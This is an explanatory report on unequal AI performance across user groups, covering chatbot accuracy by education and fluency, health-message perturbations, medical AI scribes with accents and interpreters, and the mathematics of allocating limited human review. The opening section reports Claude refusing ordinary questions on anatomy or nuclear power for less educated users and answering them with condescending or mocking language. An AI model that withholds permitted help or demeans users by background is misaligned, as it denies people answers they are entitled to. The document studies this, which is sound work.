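Refusals lower the accuracy score in these tests. Across the five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users with published scores, Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below the control, and its refusal rate for such users was 7 points above it. Refusals could therefore explain more than half of the lost accuracy. Claude refused questions on topics including nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks, though it often answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found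 condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to educated users.

GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the table's comparison. But with another set of biographies of less educated men and women from the US, Iran and China, its SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%. The drop is small in percentage points, but it means GPT-4 made at least one and a half times as many errors.

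Llama 3 scored 67.4% on SciQ for the educated American in the table, whose biography a language model had written. It scored 89.1% and 90.2% for two other educated Americans, whose biographies were adapted from those of real PhD students. The stated traits were the same, so something else in the text must have caused the difference of more than 20 points. Claude's score for less educated Iranians also varied, from 69.3% with one biography to about 80% with two others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but they had only one or two for each combination of traits. Their significance tests can therefore show that a particular biography changed the score, but it would take dozens of biographies per trait to show that the trait did.

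Claude may also have treated the biography as a character to play. The prompt didn't explain what the biography was for, and one reply contained the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", which looks like role-play. If this happened often, some of the wrong answers came from imitating an uneducated person, which is much less likely when a real person with little education asks a question.

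All three models date from early 2024, though the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in January 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with 2026 models. The results show that a chatbot can treat users this unequally, but they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems.

### Which features of non-native English matter

Most people don't tell a chatbot who they are, but their writing can reveal a lot about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the effect of the writing itself. They took requests that real users had sent to chatbots in Chinese, for help with tasks such as emails, summaries and stories, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency.

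The levels ran from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five aspects of writing: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting). One low-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The full collection, FABLE, has 190,911 prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave a random 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had one of the 34, Qwen3.8-27B, grade all the answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

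Misspellings and grammatical mistakes in the prompt did not carry over into the answers, but a separate test on three other models found that weak organization and a narrow vocabulary did. So a person who asks for help with an email because their English is poor will probably get one without spelling mistakes, but it may be less well organized than the one a fluent writer would get.

Grades for overall quality also rose with fluency. An increase of one level on a single aspect of fluency was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better, compared with 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. These estimates cover four of the five aspects and leave out organization, which overlapped too much with the others to measure separately. If the effects are additive, a prompt at the lowest level on all four would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt at the highest, though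 few pairs of real users differ that much.

Content and mechanics had the largest effects on quality, which complicates the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and structure. The models didn't copy the misspellings, but prompts with poor spelling and punctuation still tended to get worse answers.

The effect of content is harder to interpret because changing the content also changed the question somewhat. For the lowest level, the translating model was instructed to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient", and a human assistant would also do worse with a vague request. People who compared 100 translations with the originals rated how well they preserved the meaning at 4.13 out of 5, so some information was lost. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings. In these pairs, better content, vocabulary and mechanics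 were still associated with better answers, organization made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with worse answers.

That last result is odd enough to cast doubt on the exact ranking of the aspects. The grades are also noisy, since the grading model's scores correlated at only 0.55 with human raters' scores. The general finding that less fluent prompts get somewhat worse answers is more reliable, because it held across most of the writing tasks.

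### Typos and tone in messages about health

In medicine, the wording of a message could affect whether a patient gets care. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT altered 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Each cancer case paired a patient summary generated by GPT-4 with a question. The researchers inserted typos or extra spaces, changed all letters to lower case, or had a language model make the tone more anxious or more "colorful". Four models then answered, and Llama-3-8B, one of the four, also recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

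The advice on managing at home changed more often when the researchers altered the message than when they repeated the original. The difference was 7 percentage points with typos, 6 with lower case and 13 with colorful language.

A changed recommendation is more serious if it tells someone who needs care to stay at home. On these messages, colorful language increased such errors the most, by 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for lower case, 3.1 for extra spaces and 1.8 for typos. Typos were among the least harmful changes, and had no significant effect on how often the chatbot wrongly withheld a visit or a test.

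These figures count only changes towards less care, so they would also rise if the model's advice varied more in both directions. They therefore don't establish that altered messages led to less care overall. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which suggests that corrections elsewhere offset the new errors. This is still a problem for patients, because someone who wrongly stays at home gains nothing from another patient's better advice.

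In simulated consultations based on 1,333 exam-style cases, typos did make the same models' diagnoses less accurate, by 6.5 to 7.5 points depending on the format of the conversation. Writing in lower case reduced accuracy by about as much, and so did swapping the patient's gender in cases where gender was irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are brittle in general. The altered runs may also have differed from the originals in some way unrelated to the alterations.

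A later study found milder effects from typos. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, damaged texts by adding typos, substituting words that sound alike (such as "heel" for "heal") and deleting words. In 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and damage, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. In 15, it fell below half its original level. Typos did the least harm, even though the heaviest typo setting affected half the characters, and missing words did the most. The study only partly fails to replicate the MIT result, because its tasks were to classify tweets and medical abstracts and to answer questions about clinical notes, not to advise whether a patient should seek care.

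The effect of a typo also depends on which word is misspelled, since an error in a drug name can change a question's meaning in a way that an error in "the" does not. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a tool that turns clinicians' questions into database searches. Lower case, brand names and abbreviations changed the tool's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but a typo in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points.

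In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the MIT group (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tone and gender again, but not typos, by having five models and ten physicians judge altered cases. GPT-4o did about as well as the physicians on the original versions (91.7% against 90.5%), but its score fell 10 points when the patient's language became colorful. This time the models mostly erred by recommending unnecessary care.

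A rewrite might change the medical facts by accident, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. On these cases, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, a medical model. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, but this was nearly guaranteed because the cases were chosen for their unchanged majority recommendation. The models changed their advice even where the physicians' majority saw no reason to. MedGemma, the most stable model, also had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

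### From an altered prompt to a real user

To get from these experiments to a disparity between user groups, a deployer needs to know how often each group writes in the way that causes errors. Suppose a typo in a clinical term costs 5.9 points of accuracy, and such typos appear in 30% of one group's messages and 10% of another's. If nothing else differs, the gap in error rates is

$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 5.9 \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

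The shares here are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of health searches contain typos, but give no breakdown by group. A large effect in an experiment can produce a small disparity if the feature is rare or equally common in both groups. The real disparity can also be larger than the experiments suggest, because groups ask about different things and the experiments use the same questions for every group.

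The altered prompts may also be exaggerated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got some of their biographies by asking GPT-4 to describe someone "very uneducated", and they acknowledge that language models tend to produce caricatures. The colorful messages have a similar weakness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related collection, used a language model that was simply told to add colorful language so that the patient would sound more expressive, so its messages reflect the model's idea of an expressive patient.

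Chatbots can also receive users' biographical details outside experiments. ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details and uses them in later conversations, so the model may have a user's country and education even if the user doesn't mention them again. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite work by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that found worse performance when a model had personal information, including when real ChatGPT users entered the prompts themselves. This finding supports the idea that personal details can lower accuracy, but it doesn't confirm the specific gaps between nationalities or levels of education.

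A user's dialect or script can reveal who they are even when a chatbot has no stored profile of them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews tests in which models often failed at reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standard English. It also describes a study of Indian languages in which models did worse on messages typed in Latin letters, as many people type them, than on messages in the native script. The models seemed to understand what the user wanted in either script.

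Most of these experiments also test only the first answer. A real user can rephrase the question or ask for a better draft, which may partly make up for a worse first answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that the extra time and effort still put the less fluent user at a disadvantage.

A chatbot can give some groups worse answers without saying anything false. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared medical advice for patients described as belonging to different groups and found that the advice for intersex patients was harder to read than the advice for men and women. Such advice could still be entirely correct, as could a poorly organized email or an answer with a condescending tone, so an error rate that counts false statements misses these problems.

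### Why human review seldom reaches these answers

The clinic's scribe produces a draft for a doctor to sign, whereas a chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the person who asked. When it does, the share reviewed in the formula for residual error is zero, so each group's error rate stays at its original level.

Checking every answer before the user sees it is rarely practical. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, so a service that gives a million answers a day would need more than 4,000 reviewers, and its users would have to wait. The deployer can read a sample of conversations afterwards, but by then the user may have acted on the answer.

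Review before sending is feasible in some settings, such as patient portals where a model drafts replies for clinicians. But as with the clinic's notes, a reviewer who reads one reply at a time can't see unequal treatment. A polite refusal to answer a question about anatomy may look like reasonable caution to a reviewer who hasn't seen the full answer the same model gave an educated American. The reviewer would see that answer only if someone sent the question again with a different biography.

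For most chatbot answers, the only reviewer is the user. People with little education or limited English are often less able to spot mistakes, and in some of these experiments chatbots also make more mistakes in answering them. If these users catch a smaller share of the errors than other users do, the ratio between the groups' error rates grows after review, as it did for the patients with long pauses whose doctor missed more omissions.

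## Medical scribes and job interviews: simulations, surveys and complaints

A clinician signs every note that a medical scribe produces, while most chatbots have no such reviewer. A speech recognition error can disappear or get worse at each of several steps before the clinician signs. Differences in error rates between accents, measured on recorded speech, therefore don't translate directly into differences in the finished notes.

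### From the patient's voice to the signed note

An AI scribe may edit the audio before transcribing it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises health organisations to ask whether a product removes extended silences. Removing silences could help a patient with aphasia, because Whisper invented text in such gaps, but a crude filter may also cut quiet or broken-off words. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports experts' concerns about compression, which discards sound that the software treats as inessential before the audio reaches the recogniser.

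A transcript must record the right words and attribute them to the right speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a wrong speaker label can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described such mix-ups when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Patients who need a carer or an interpreter face this risk at every visit, however well the software recognises their own speech.

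The language model that drafts the note can repair some errors from context. If the transcript has a diabetic patient taking "met forming", the model can correct this to metformin. If the recogniser drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the sentence still makes sense and gives the model no cue to correct it. Drafting also adds errors. Fox and colleagues describe a telephone consultation in which the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The draft still recorded a physical examination, including a description of the rash.

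Finally, the clinician reads the draft and corrects the errors they notice. In the study of clinicians' edits, eight clinicians linked wrong terms in the drafts to accents or unclear audio. If the clinician catches every such error, the patient's record is as good as anyone else's, and the disparity only adds to the clinician's work.

### Seven accents and no significant difference

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested whether accents affect the note itself. The study appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in a medical informatics journal the following year. In a simulated doctor's surgery in Bristol, actors acted out consultations about problems such as headache, diarrhoea and sleep apnoea. The researchers corrected the transcripts of five consultations by hand, turned them into scripts, and had speech software read them aloud in different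 accents.

*Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a summary of the published paper, lists generated American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish voices and a neutral reference voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part. In the generated versions, either the doctor or the patient had an accent, and the other spoke in the reference voice. One scribe product wrote notes for all 70 consultations. The researchers compared the notes with the transcripts and counted omissions, factual inaccuracies and hallucinations.

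Errors per note did not differ significantly with the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). Most errors were omissions, and the median number of inaccuracies and hallucinations was at or near zero for every accent. Notes for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents had the most omissions, with a median of three.

The results were different for speech impairments. Draper and colleagues tested the scribe on public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and measured the share of words it recognised. Accuracy was nearly perfect for cleft palate and vowel disorders. It fell sharply for phonological impairment (p < 0.001), in which a speaker regularly swaps or drops certain sounds. Articulation disorders also caused many errors.

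The accent and impairment tests measured different outputs, so their results do not show that scribes handle accents better than some impairments. The accent test counted errors in notes, while the impairment recordings were not medical conversations, so the scribe produced only transcripts of them. Accented voices also led to transcript errors: the scribe confused short function words, misplaced the boundaries between words, replaced rare words and names, and lost final sounds that carried a negation. Nobody has tested how many of the transcript errors for phonological impairment would reach a note.

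### Why the accent gap might have disappeared

Tests on recorded speech found large accent gaps. The simplest explanation for why this experiment found none is that it was small. Its 70 consultations were 14 versions of each of five scripts, so each accent contributed only about five notes in each role and type of voice.

Suppose that notes for the reference voice contain 2.5 errors on average, that an accent doubles this, and that the counts vary like other random counts (a Poisson distribution). Five notes of each kind would then contain about 12.5 and 25 errors. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{12.5+25} \approx 6.1$, so the expected difference is

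$$\frac{25-12.5}{6.1} \approx 2.0$$

standard deviations, right at the usual threshold for significance. A direct comparison of the two accents would therefore miss a doubling about half the time, and a comparison of all seven accents at once would probably miss it more often. A tripling would almost always show up.

Another part of the same study illustrates the problem. Actors played patients with five personality types, in four consultations each. The median number of errors was 3.5 for extraverted patients and 1.5 for conscientious ones, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

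The p-values of 0.851 and 0.98 could come from the study's design rather than from equality between accents. Every accent used the same five scripts, and some scripts are harder to summarise than others. If a test treats the notes as unrelated, it counts the differences between scripts as random noise within each accent, which can hide a small accent effect.

Clean, scripted speech is probably a better explanation than the generated voices. Draper and colleagues got similar error totals from human and generated patients, although only 15 consultations used human voices. The human speakers also worked from the scripts, so their recordings lacked most of the false starts and interruptions of a real visit. Metzger and colleagues found the wider accent gaps in unscripted speech.

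Invented scenarios also seem to be easier for scribes. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 43.4% of notes from recorded mock consultations with UK clinicians had a verified failure, compared with 18.3% for scenarios the researchers wrote with planted traps and 13.5% for those they wrote without traps. The consultations also differed in other ways, such as their topics, so scripting may not explain the whole difference.

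Summarising must also remove many word errors, because most words in a conversation never reach the note. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, an earlier study, used simulated consultations that lasted about seven minutes on average, or roughly 1,000 words. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER was 2 percentage points higher for Indian accents than for US ones, which would mean about 20 more wrong words per consultation. If one wrong word in 20 changes something that belongs in the note, the accent adds one error to each note. A study with five notes per accent would miss an effect of that size more than 80% of the time.

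The choice of product could also matter, because speech recognisers differ widely in how they handle accents, and Draper and colleagues tested only one scribe. Tests of other scribes don't always help, because some of those tests skip the audio. Fox and colleagues gave one of their three products a finished transcript, so half of the 565 notes in their audit could not contain a recognition error.

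The simulation is good evidence that accents did not triple this scribe's errors on clean audio. It provides little evidence about smaller effects, such as a 50% increase in errors for patients with a certain accent, which would still be worth knowing about. Since most of the errors were omissions, any such increase would also consist largely of omissions, which are the hardest errors for a reviewer to notice.

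### When the reviewer has heard the same mistake

When a patient needs an interpreter, the scribe can also copy the interpreter's mistakes into the note. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, wrote five medical scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted them out as patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers then played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025 and checked which errors reached the notes.

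| Interpreter errors | Number | In vendor A's notes | In vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| In what the patient said | 10 | 80% | 100% |
| In what the clinician said | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Omissions | 9 | 67% | 78% |
| Substitutions | 7 | 57% | 57% |
| Additions | 4 | 25% | 25% |

Even a careful review by the doctor catches almost none of the errors an interpreter makes in conveying what the patient said. A doctor who speaks no Spanish hears only the interpreter's English, so a note that repeats the interpreter's mistake matches the doctor's memory of the visit.

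The scribe doesn't cause this problem, since a doctor who wrote the note without it would make the same mistake. The scribe could help, because the recording contains the patient's original words. In two of the ten cases, vendor A's note included a symptom that the patient had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out. One was a child's wheezing and the other a yellow crust on a rash.

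When an interpreter mistranslates what the clinician said, a correct note can hide a dangerous misunderstanding. In one scenario, the doctor recommends two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter says every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues count this as an error that did not spread, and the doctor would find nothing in the notes to correct. But a patient who followed the interpreter's version could take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, above the usual adult maximum of 4 grams.

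Some cases are hard to classify. In one, the doctor asked about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter translated only the part about blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied having either. If such unsupported denials don't count as interpreter errors, the overall rates fall from 55% and 60% to 45% and 55%.

Twenty scripted errors are too few to compare the vendors, and results may differ in other languages. The rates apply only after an interpreter has made a mistake, so to estimate how many extra errors end up in the notes of patients who use interpreters, a clinic would need to know how often its own interpreters make each kind of mistake.

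### What doctors notice

Scribes have written far more notes in real clinics than in any simulation, but hardly any published studies compare their results between groups of patients. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in use, one of them covering about 2.5 million encounters. All but one measured efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction. None reported results by language or demographic group, although the organisations involved may have such results internally.

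The best substitute so far is a survey of doctors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, and 141 of them used a scribe. Of these users, 38% said errors were more likely in consultations with several people in the room, and 35% named complex medical histories. Fewer named patients whose first language is not English (31%), speech impairments (21%), noisy rooms (20%) and cognitive impairments (13%).

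These percentages are shares of GPs and don't directly measure how often the notes are wrong. The figure for speech impairments is lower than the one for language, but a GP who rarely sees patients with severe speech impairments would have little to report even if every such note were full of errors. The 31% corresponds to about 44 doctors, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 24% to 39%. The answers mostly describe one scribe, Heidi Health, which 86% of the users had.

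Still, the doctors' answers agree with other evidence where they overlap. Speech impairments caused many errors in tests of speech recognisers, and clinicians in the study of edits also blamed extra speakers and accents. Blease and colleagues suggest more checking, or no scribe, for consultations with interpreters, several participants or complicated histories. That would be a simple form of risk-stratified review that a doctor could apply without measuring anything.

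In the same survey, about 41% of users said they corrected nearly all of their AI-generated documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Some doctors in the second group may have easier patients or a better microphone. Others may read less carefully. A survey can't distinguish between the two because doctors can't report errors they missed.

Scribes have since become much more common. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that about 40% of UK GPs have used one, compared with the 14% who were using one in the 2025 survey.

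### What patients notice

Many patients can now read their own notes, so they can find some of the errors their doctors miss. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. Healthwatch England heard from several patients who had found mistakes that a health professional had overlooked in AI-written summaries.

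One patient was a health professional herself. Her scan result read "null demyelination", meaning it showed no damage to the protective coating of her nerves. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that the scribe dropped "null" and so recorded that she had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

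The woman with the scan was unusually well placed to catch the error. A patient who speaks little English or has a cognitive impairment is less likely to notice a mistake and may find it harder to get it corrected. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say. Their GP practice had not acted on two letters from their speech and language therapist about the adjustments they needed.

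The stories prove that such errors get past clinicians, but they can't show how often this happens or which patients are most at risk. Suppose a health service produces 100,000 notes, 2% of them for patients with long pauses, and that after review 12% of these patients' notes and 4% of everyone else's are still wrong. That makes 240 wrong notes for patients with long pauses and 3,920 for the others. If one wrong note in a hundred leads to a complaint, the service receives about two complaints from patients with long pauses and about 39 from everyone else. Patients with long pauses face three times the risk but send only about 6% of the complaints, so a manager who doesn't know how many notes each group has would not suspect a disparity.

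Most patients also wouldn't know whether a mistake came from a scribe. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of any AI scribe, though many of them probably had none. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. Until that is known, the stories can't show that patients would be better off without the software.

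In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the note. Healthwatch England suggests that sufficient checking may also reduce the higher risk for people with accents or communication difficulties. Checking may well reduce errors for everyone, but if clinicians catch the same share of errors in every group, the ratio between the groups' error rates will stay the same.

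### Who is responsible for checking the product

The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English health service and that no national body oversees them. However, NHS England required companies joining its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* to hold class 1 medical device accreditation, the lowest-risk class, for which no outside body has to certify the product.

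The rules became clearer and looser on 29 July 2026. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, classes a scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, but not if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters. A summarising tool also becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. Whether any of the 27 products needs device approval therefore depends on its features and its marketing.

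In all five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices, a clinician reviews the output. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter NHS England sent to NHS trusts on the same day, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that this places responsibility on individual clinicians and trusts.

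Deployers are also responsible for finding disparities. NHS England warns in its guidance that scribes may work less well with some accents, with speakers of English as a second language and with speech disorders, and tells organisations to confirm that a product works for patients with different accents. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which now lists 30 suppliers, leaves all assurance to local organisations. That is a lot to ask of a small GP practice, which would need recordings from each group, correct transcripts for comparison, and far more than five notes per accent.

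Central testing only helps if it is large enough. Ontario's government recommended particular scribes to doctors. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the province's auditor general reviewed tests of these products on two simulated conversations and found incorrect, incomplete and invented information. Two conversations were enough to show that the products made mistakes, but too few to compare groups of patients.

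### Job interviews, social work and the courts

In hiring, human review can miss the people whom the software treats worst. Suppose an employer uses software to transcribe and score recorded interviews, and recruiters watch only the fifth with the highest scores. If the software garbles an applicant's answers because of an accent and gives a low score, no recruiter watches the recording, so the review can't correct the wrongful rejection.

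The recognition gap also exists in hiring. In 2025 the legal scholar Natalie Sheard cited one hiring vendor's own figures, which showed a WER below 10% for English speakers in the US and between 12% and 22% for some groups of non-native speakers. These figures don't show how many applicants lost a job, because that depends on how much a misrecognized word changes the score.

A complaint from March 2025 shows how hard it is for an applicant to find out. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed it against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which runs a video interview platform. They acted for a Deaf Indigenous Intuit employee who had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and after her rejection she received feedback advising her to practise "active listening".

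Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in this interview. An applicant cannot check that claim. Such complaints also may not produce a public answer, because US law bars the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the two agencies that received this one, from publishing charges.

Social workers use scribes much as doctors do, and their notes can affect whether a child stays with a family. In interviews published in 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, one social worker described an AI summary that wrongly recorded suicidal thoughts. Some interviewees spent only minutes checking a transcript, while others spent up to an hour. These are again individual accounts and don't show how often errors occur, but they suggest that the amount of review can vary widely even under a policy of checking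 everything.

In court, the person who checks a transcript may struggle with the same speech as the software. In *Testifying while Black*, Jones, Kalfeld and colleagues (2019) played recordings of African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia. The reporters got about 83% of the words right, though their certification requires at least 95%. Speech recognisers already make more errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and reviewers like these would probably also miss more errors for Black speakers when correcting an AI transcript against the recording.

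## The mathematics of dividing a fixed amount of review

A deployer that can't check every output has to choose which ones to check. Besides the AI's error rate for each group, it needs to know how much harm the errors do, how much each review costs, and what share of the errors people catch. That share may be lower for some groups than for others, as with the Philadelphia court reporters.

### The value of one review

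Suppose output $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$, a reviewer would catch the error with probability $d_i$, an uncaught error does harm $h_i$, and the review costs $c_i$, with harm and cost in the same unit. The average net value of the review is then

$$v_i = p_i d_i h_i - c_i$$

A deployer with unlimited staff should review every output for which $v_i$ is positive. If it can do only $k$ reviews, it should choose the $k$ outputs with the highest $v_i$, leaving out any whose value isn't positive. This selection is optimal because whenever a reviewed output has a lower value than an unreviewed one, swapping them raises the total.

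Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and reviewers can check 1,000 of them. Group A receives 9,000 of the outputs, with an error rate of 1%, and group B receives the other 1,000, with an error rate of 10%, so there are 90 errors in A and 100 in B. Suppose also that all errors do equal harm, all reviews take the same amount of staff time, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. One review then catches an average of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 errors in group A and 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 in group B.

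| Policy | Catch rate in A / B | Error in A | Error in B | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 1% | 10% | 190 |
| Uniform: 900 reviews for A, 100 for B | 80% / 80% | 0.92% | 9.2% | 174.8 |
| All 1,000 reviews for B | 80% / 80% | 1% | 2% | 110 |
| Uniform | 80% / 40% | 0.92% | 9.6% | 178.8 |
| All 1,000 reviews for B | 80% / 40% | 1% | 6% | 150 |

Giving every review to group B leaves 7.2 more errors in group A and 72 fewer in group B than uniform review does. Group B's error rate falls from 10 times group A's to twice group A's. It would take about 5,260 uniform reviews to reach the same total of 110 errors.

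The policy still works if reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in group B. The break-even point comes where a review is worth the same in both groups:

$$0.10 \times d_B = 0.01 \times 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_B = 8\%$$

If reviewers catch less than 8% of the errors in group B, the reviews should go to group A, even though the AI errs ten times as often for group B. With a disparity this large, the deployer doesn't need precise figures, because group B keeps priority unless reviewers are ten times worse at finding errors there. If the AI erred only 1.4 times as often for group B, a modest difference in catch rates would reverse the order.

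### Chow's reject option and diminishing returns

The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when such a machine should decline to name a smudged character. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern notation. The machine should reject input $x$ when

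$$\max_z \eta_z(x) \le 1 - c(x)$$

where $\eta_z(x)$ is the probability that $z$ is the right answer and $c(x)$ is the cost of rejecting, on a scale where an error costs 1. The left side is the chance that the machine's best guess is right, so it should reject when the chance of an error is at least $c$. If a rejection costs a twentieth as much as an error, the machine should reject every character that it has at least a 5% chance of getting wrong. This is the review rule with a harm of 1 and a perfect reviewer.

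Chow also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which corresponds to a fixed number of reviews. This version suits a deployer that can't quantify the harm of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses another option for such a deployer, which is to set a maximum error rate for the cases the machine keeps and let it keep as many as possible.

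Reviewers make mistakes too, so reviewing an output that is hard for the AI helps only if the person would do better. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proved that when a deployer can send only a certain share of cases to people, it should send those where the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by the most.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, restated the rule to include unequal harms, fallible reviewers and a review budget, and credited Chow with the basic comparison. In their example, a model predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They assume that missing a warm day is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and a false alarm as bad as doing three. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" is then worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction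 of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33%.

They also derive how good a reviewer has to be. Their reviewer decides each case afresh and so can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If such a reviewer is right with probability $a$, one review removes on average

$$a - (1 - p)$$

errors, which is positive only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the cases reviewed. In the two-group example, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time improves the outputs in group B, where the AI is right 90% of the time, but makes those in group A worse, where it is right 99% of the time. Uniform review by this person would raise the total from 190 errors to 221. Giving every review to B would lower it to 140. The earlier formula for residual error misses this danger because it assumes that reviewers add no mistakes.

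Yu and colleagues also prove that review has diminishing returns. Each further review goes to a case no more valuable to review than the last, so the remaining loss falls steeply at first and then flattens as reviews are added. Chow described the same trade-off for character readers in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the trade as most effective initially and less rewarding as the desired error rate gets lower.

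In the two-group example, the first 1,000 targeted reviews catch 80 errors, and each further thousand catches 8. Under uniform review, every thousand catches 15.2. After 10,000 reviews, staff have read everything once, and both policies leave 38 errors. Targeting therefore helps most when reviews are scarce, and its advantage here peaks at 1,000 reviews.

An experiment on chest X-rays shows the same pattern. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) paired an image classifier with five radiologists who had read the same 500 X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist, the majority reading of the other four served as the correct answer. They compared random review with a policy that estimated, before review, how much the radiologist's reading would improve the decision. The table shows the additional correct decisions per 100 images when all errors are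 equally harmful.

| Share reviewed | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 20.2 | 33.3 |

Random review adds about 0.4 correct decisions per image reviewed at every budget. Targeted review adds 0.92 at the smallest budget and 0.67 at the largest. These gains are large because the classifier was often wrong on these images, so a deployer with a more accurate model should expect much less from each review.

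### When uniform review is as good as any other

If $v_i$ is the same for every output, every way of dividing the reviews catches the same amount of harm, so uniform review is optimal but no better than the others. In the example, this happens when the catch rate in group B is 8%, or when an error in group A does ten times as much harm.

Uniform review is also as good as any other allocation if the deployer doesn't know each output's user group or anything else that predicts errors. As far as the deployer can tell, each of the 10,000 outputs then has a 1.9% chance of being wrong, and reviewing any 1,000 of them catches 15.2 errors on average.

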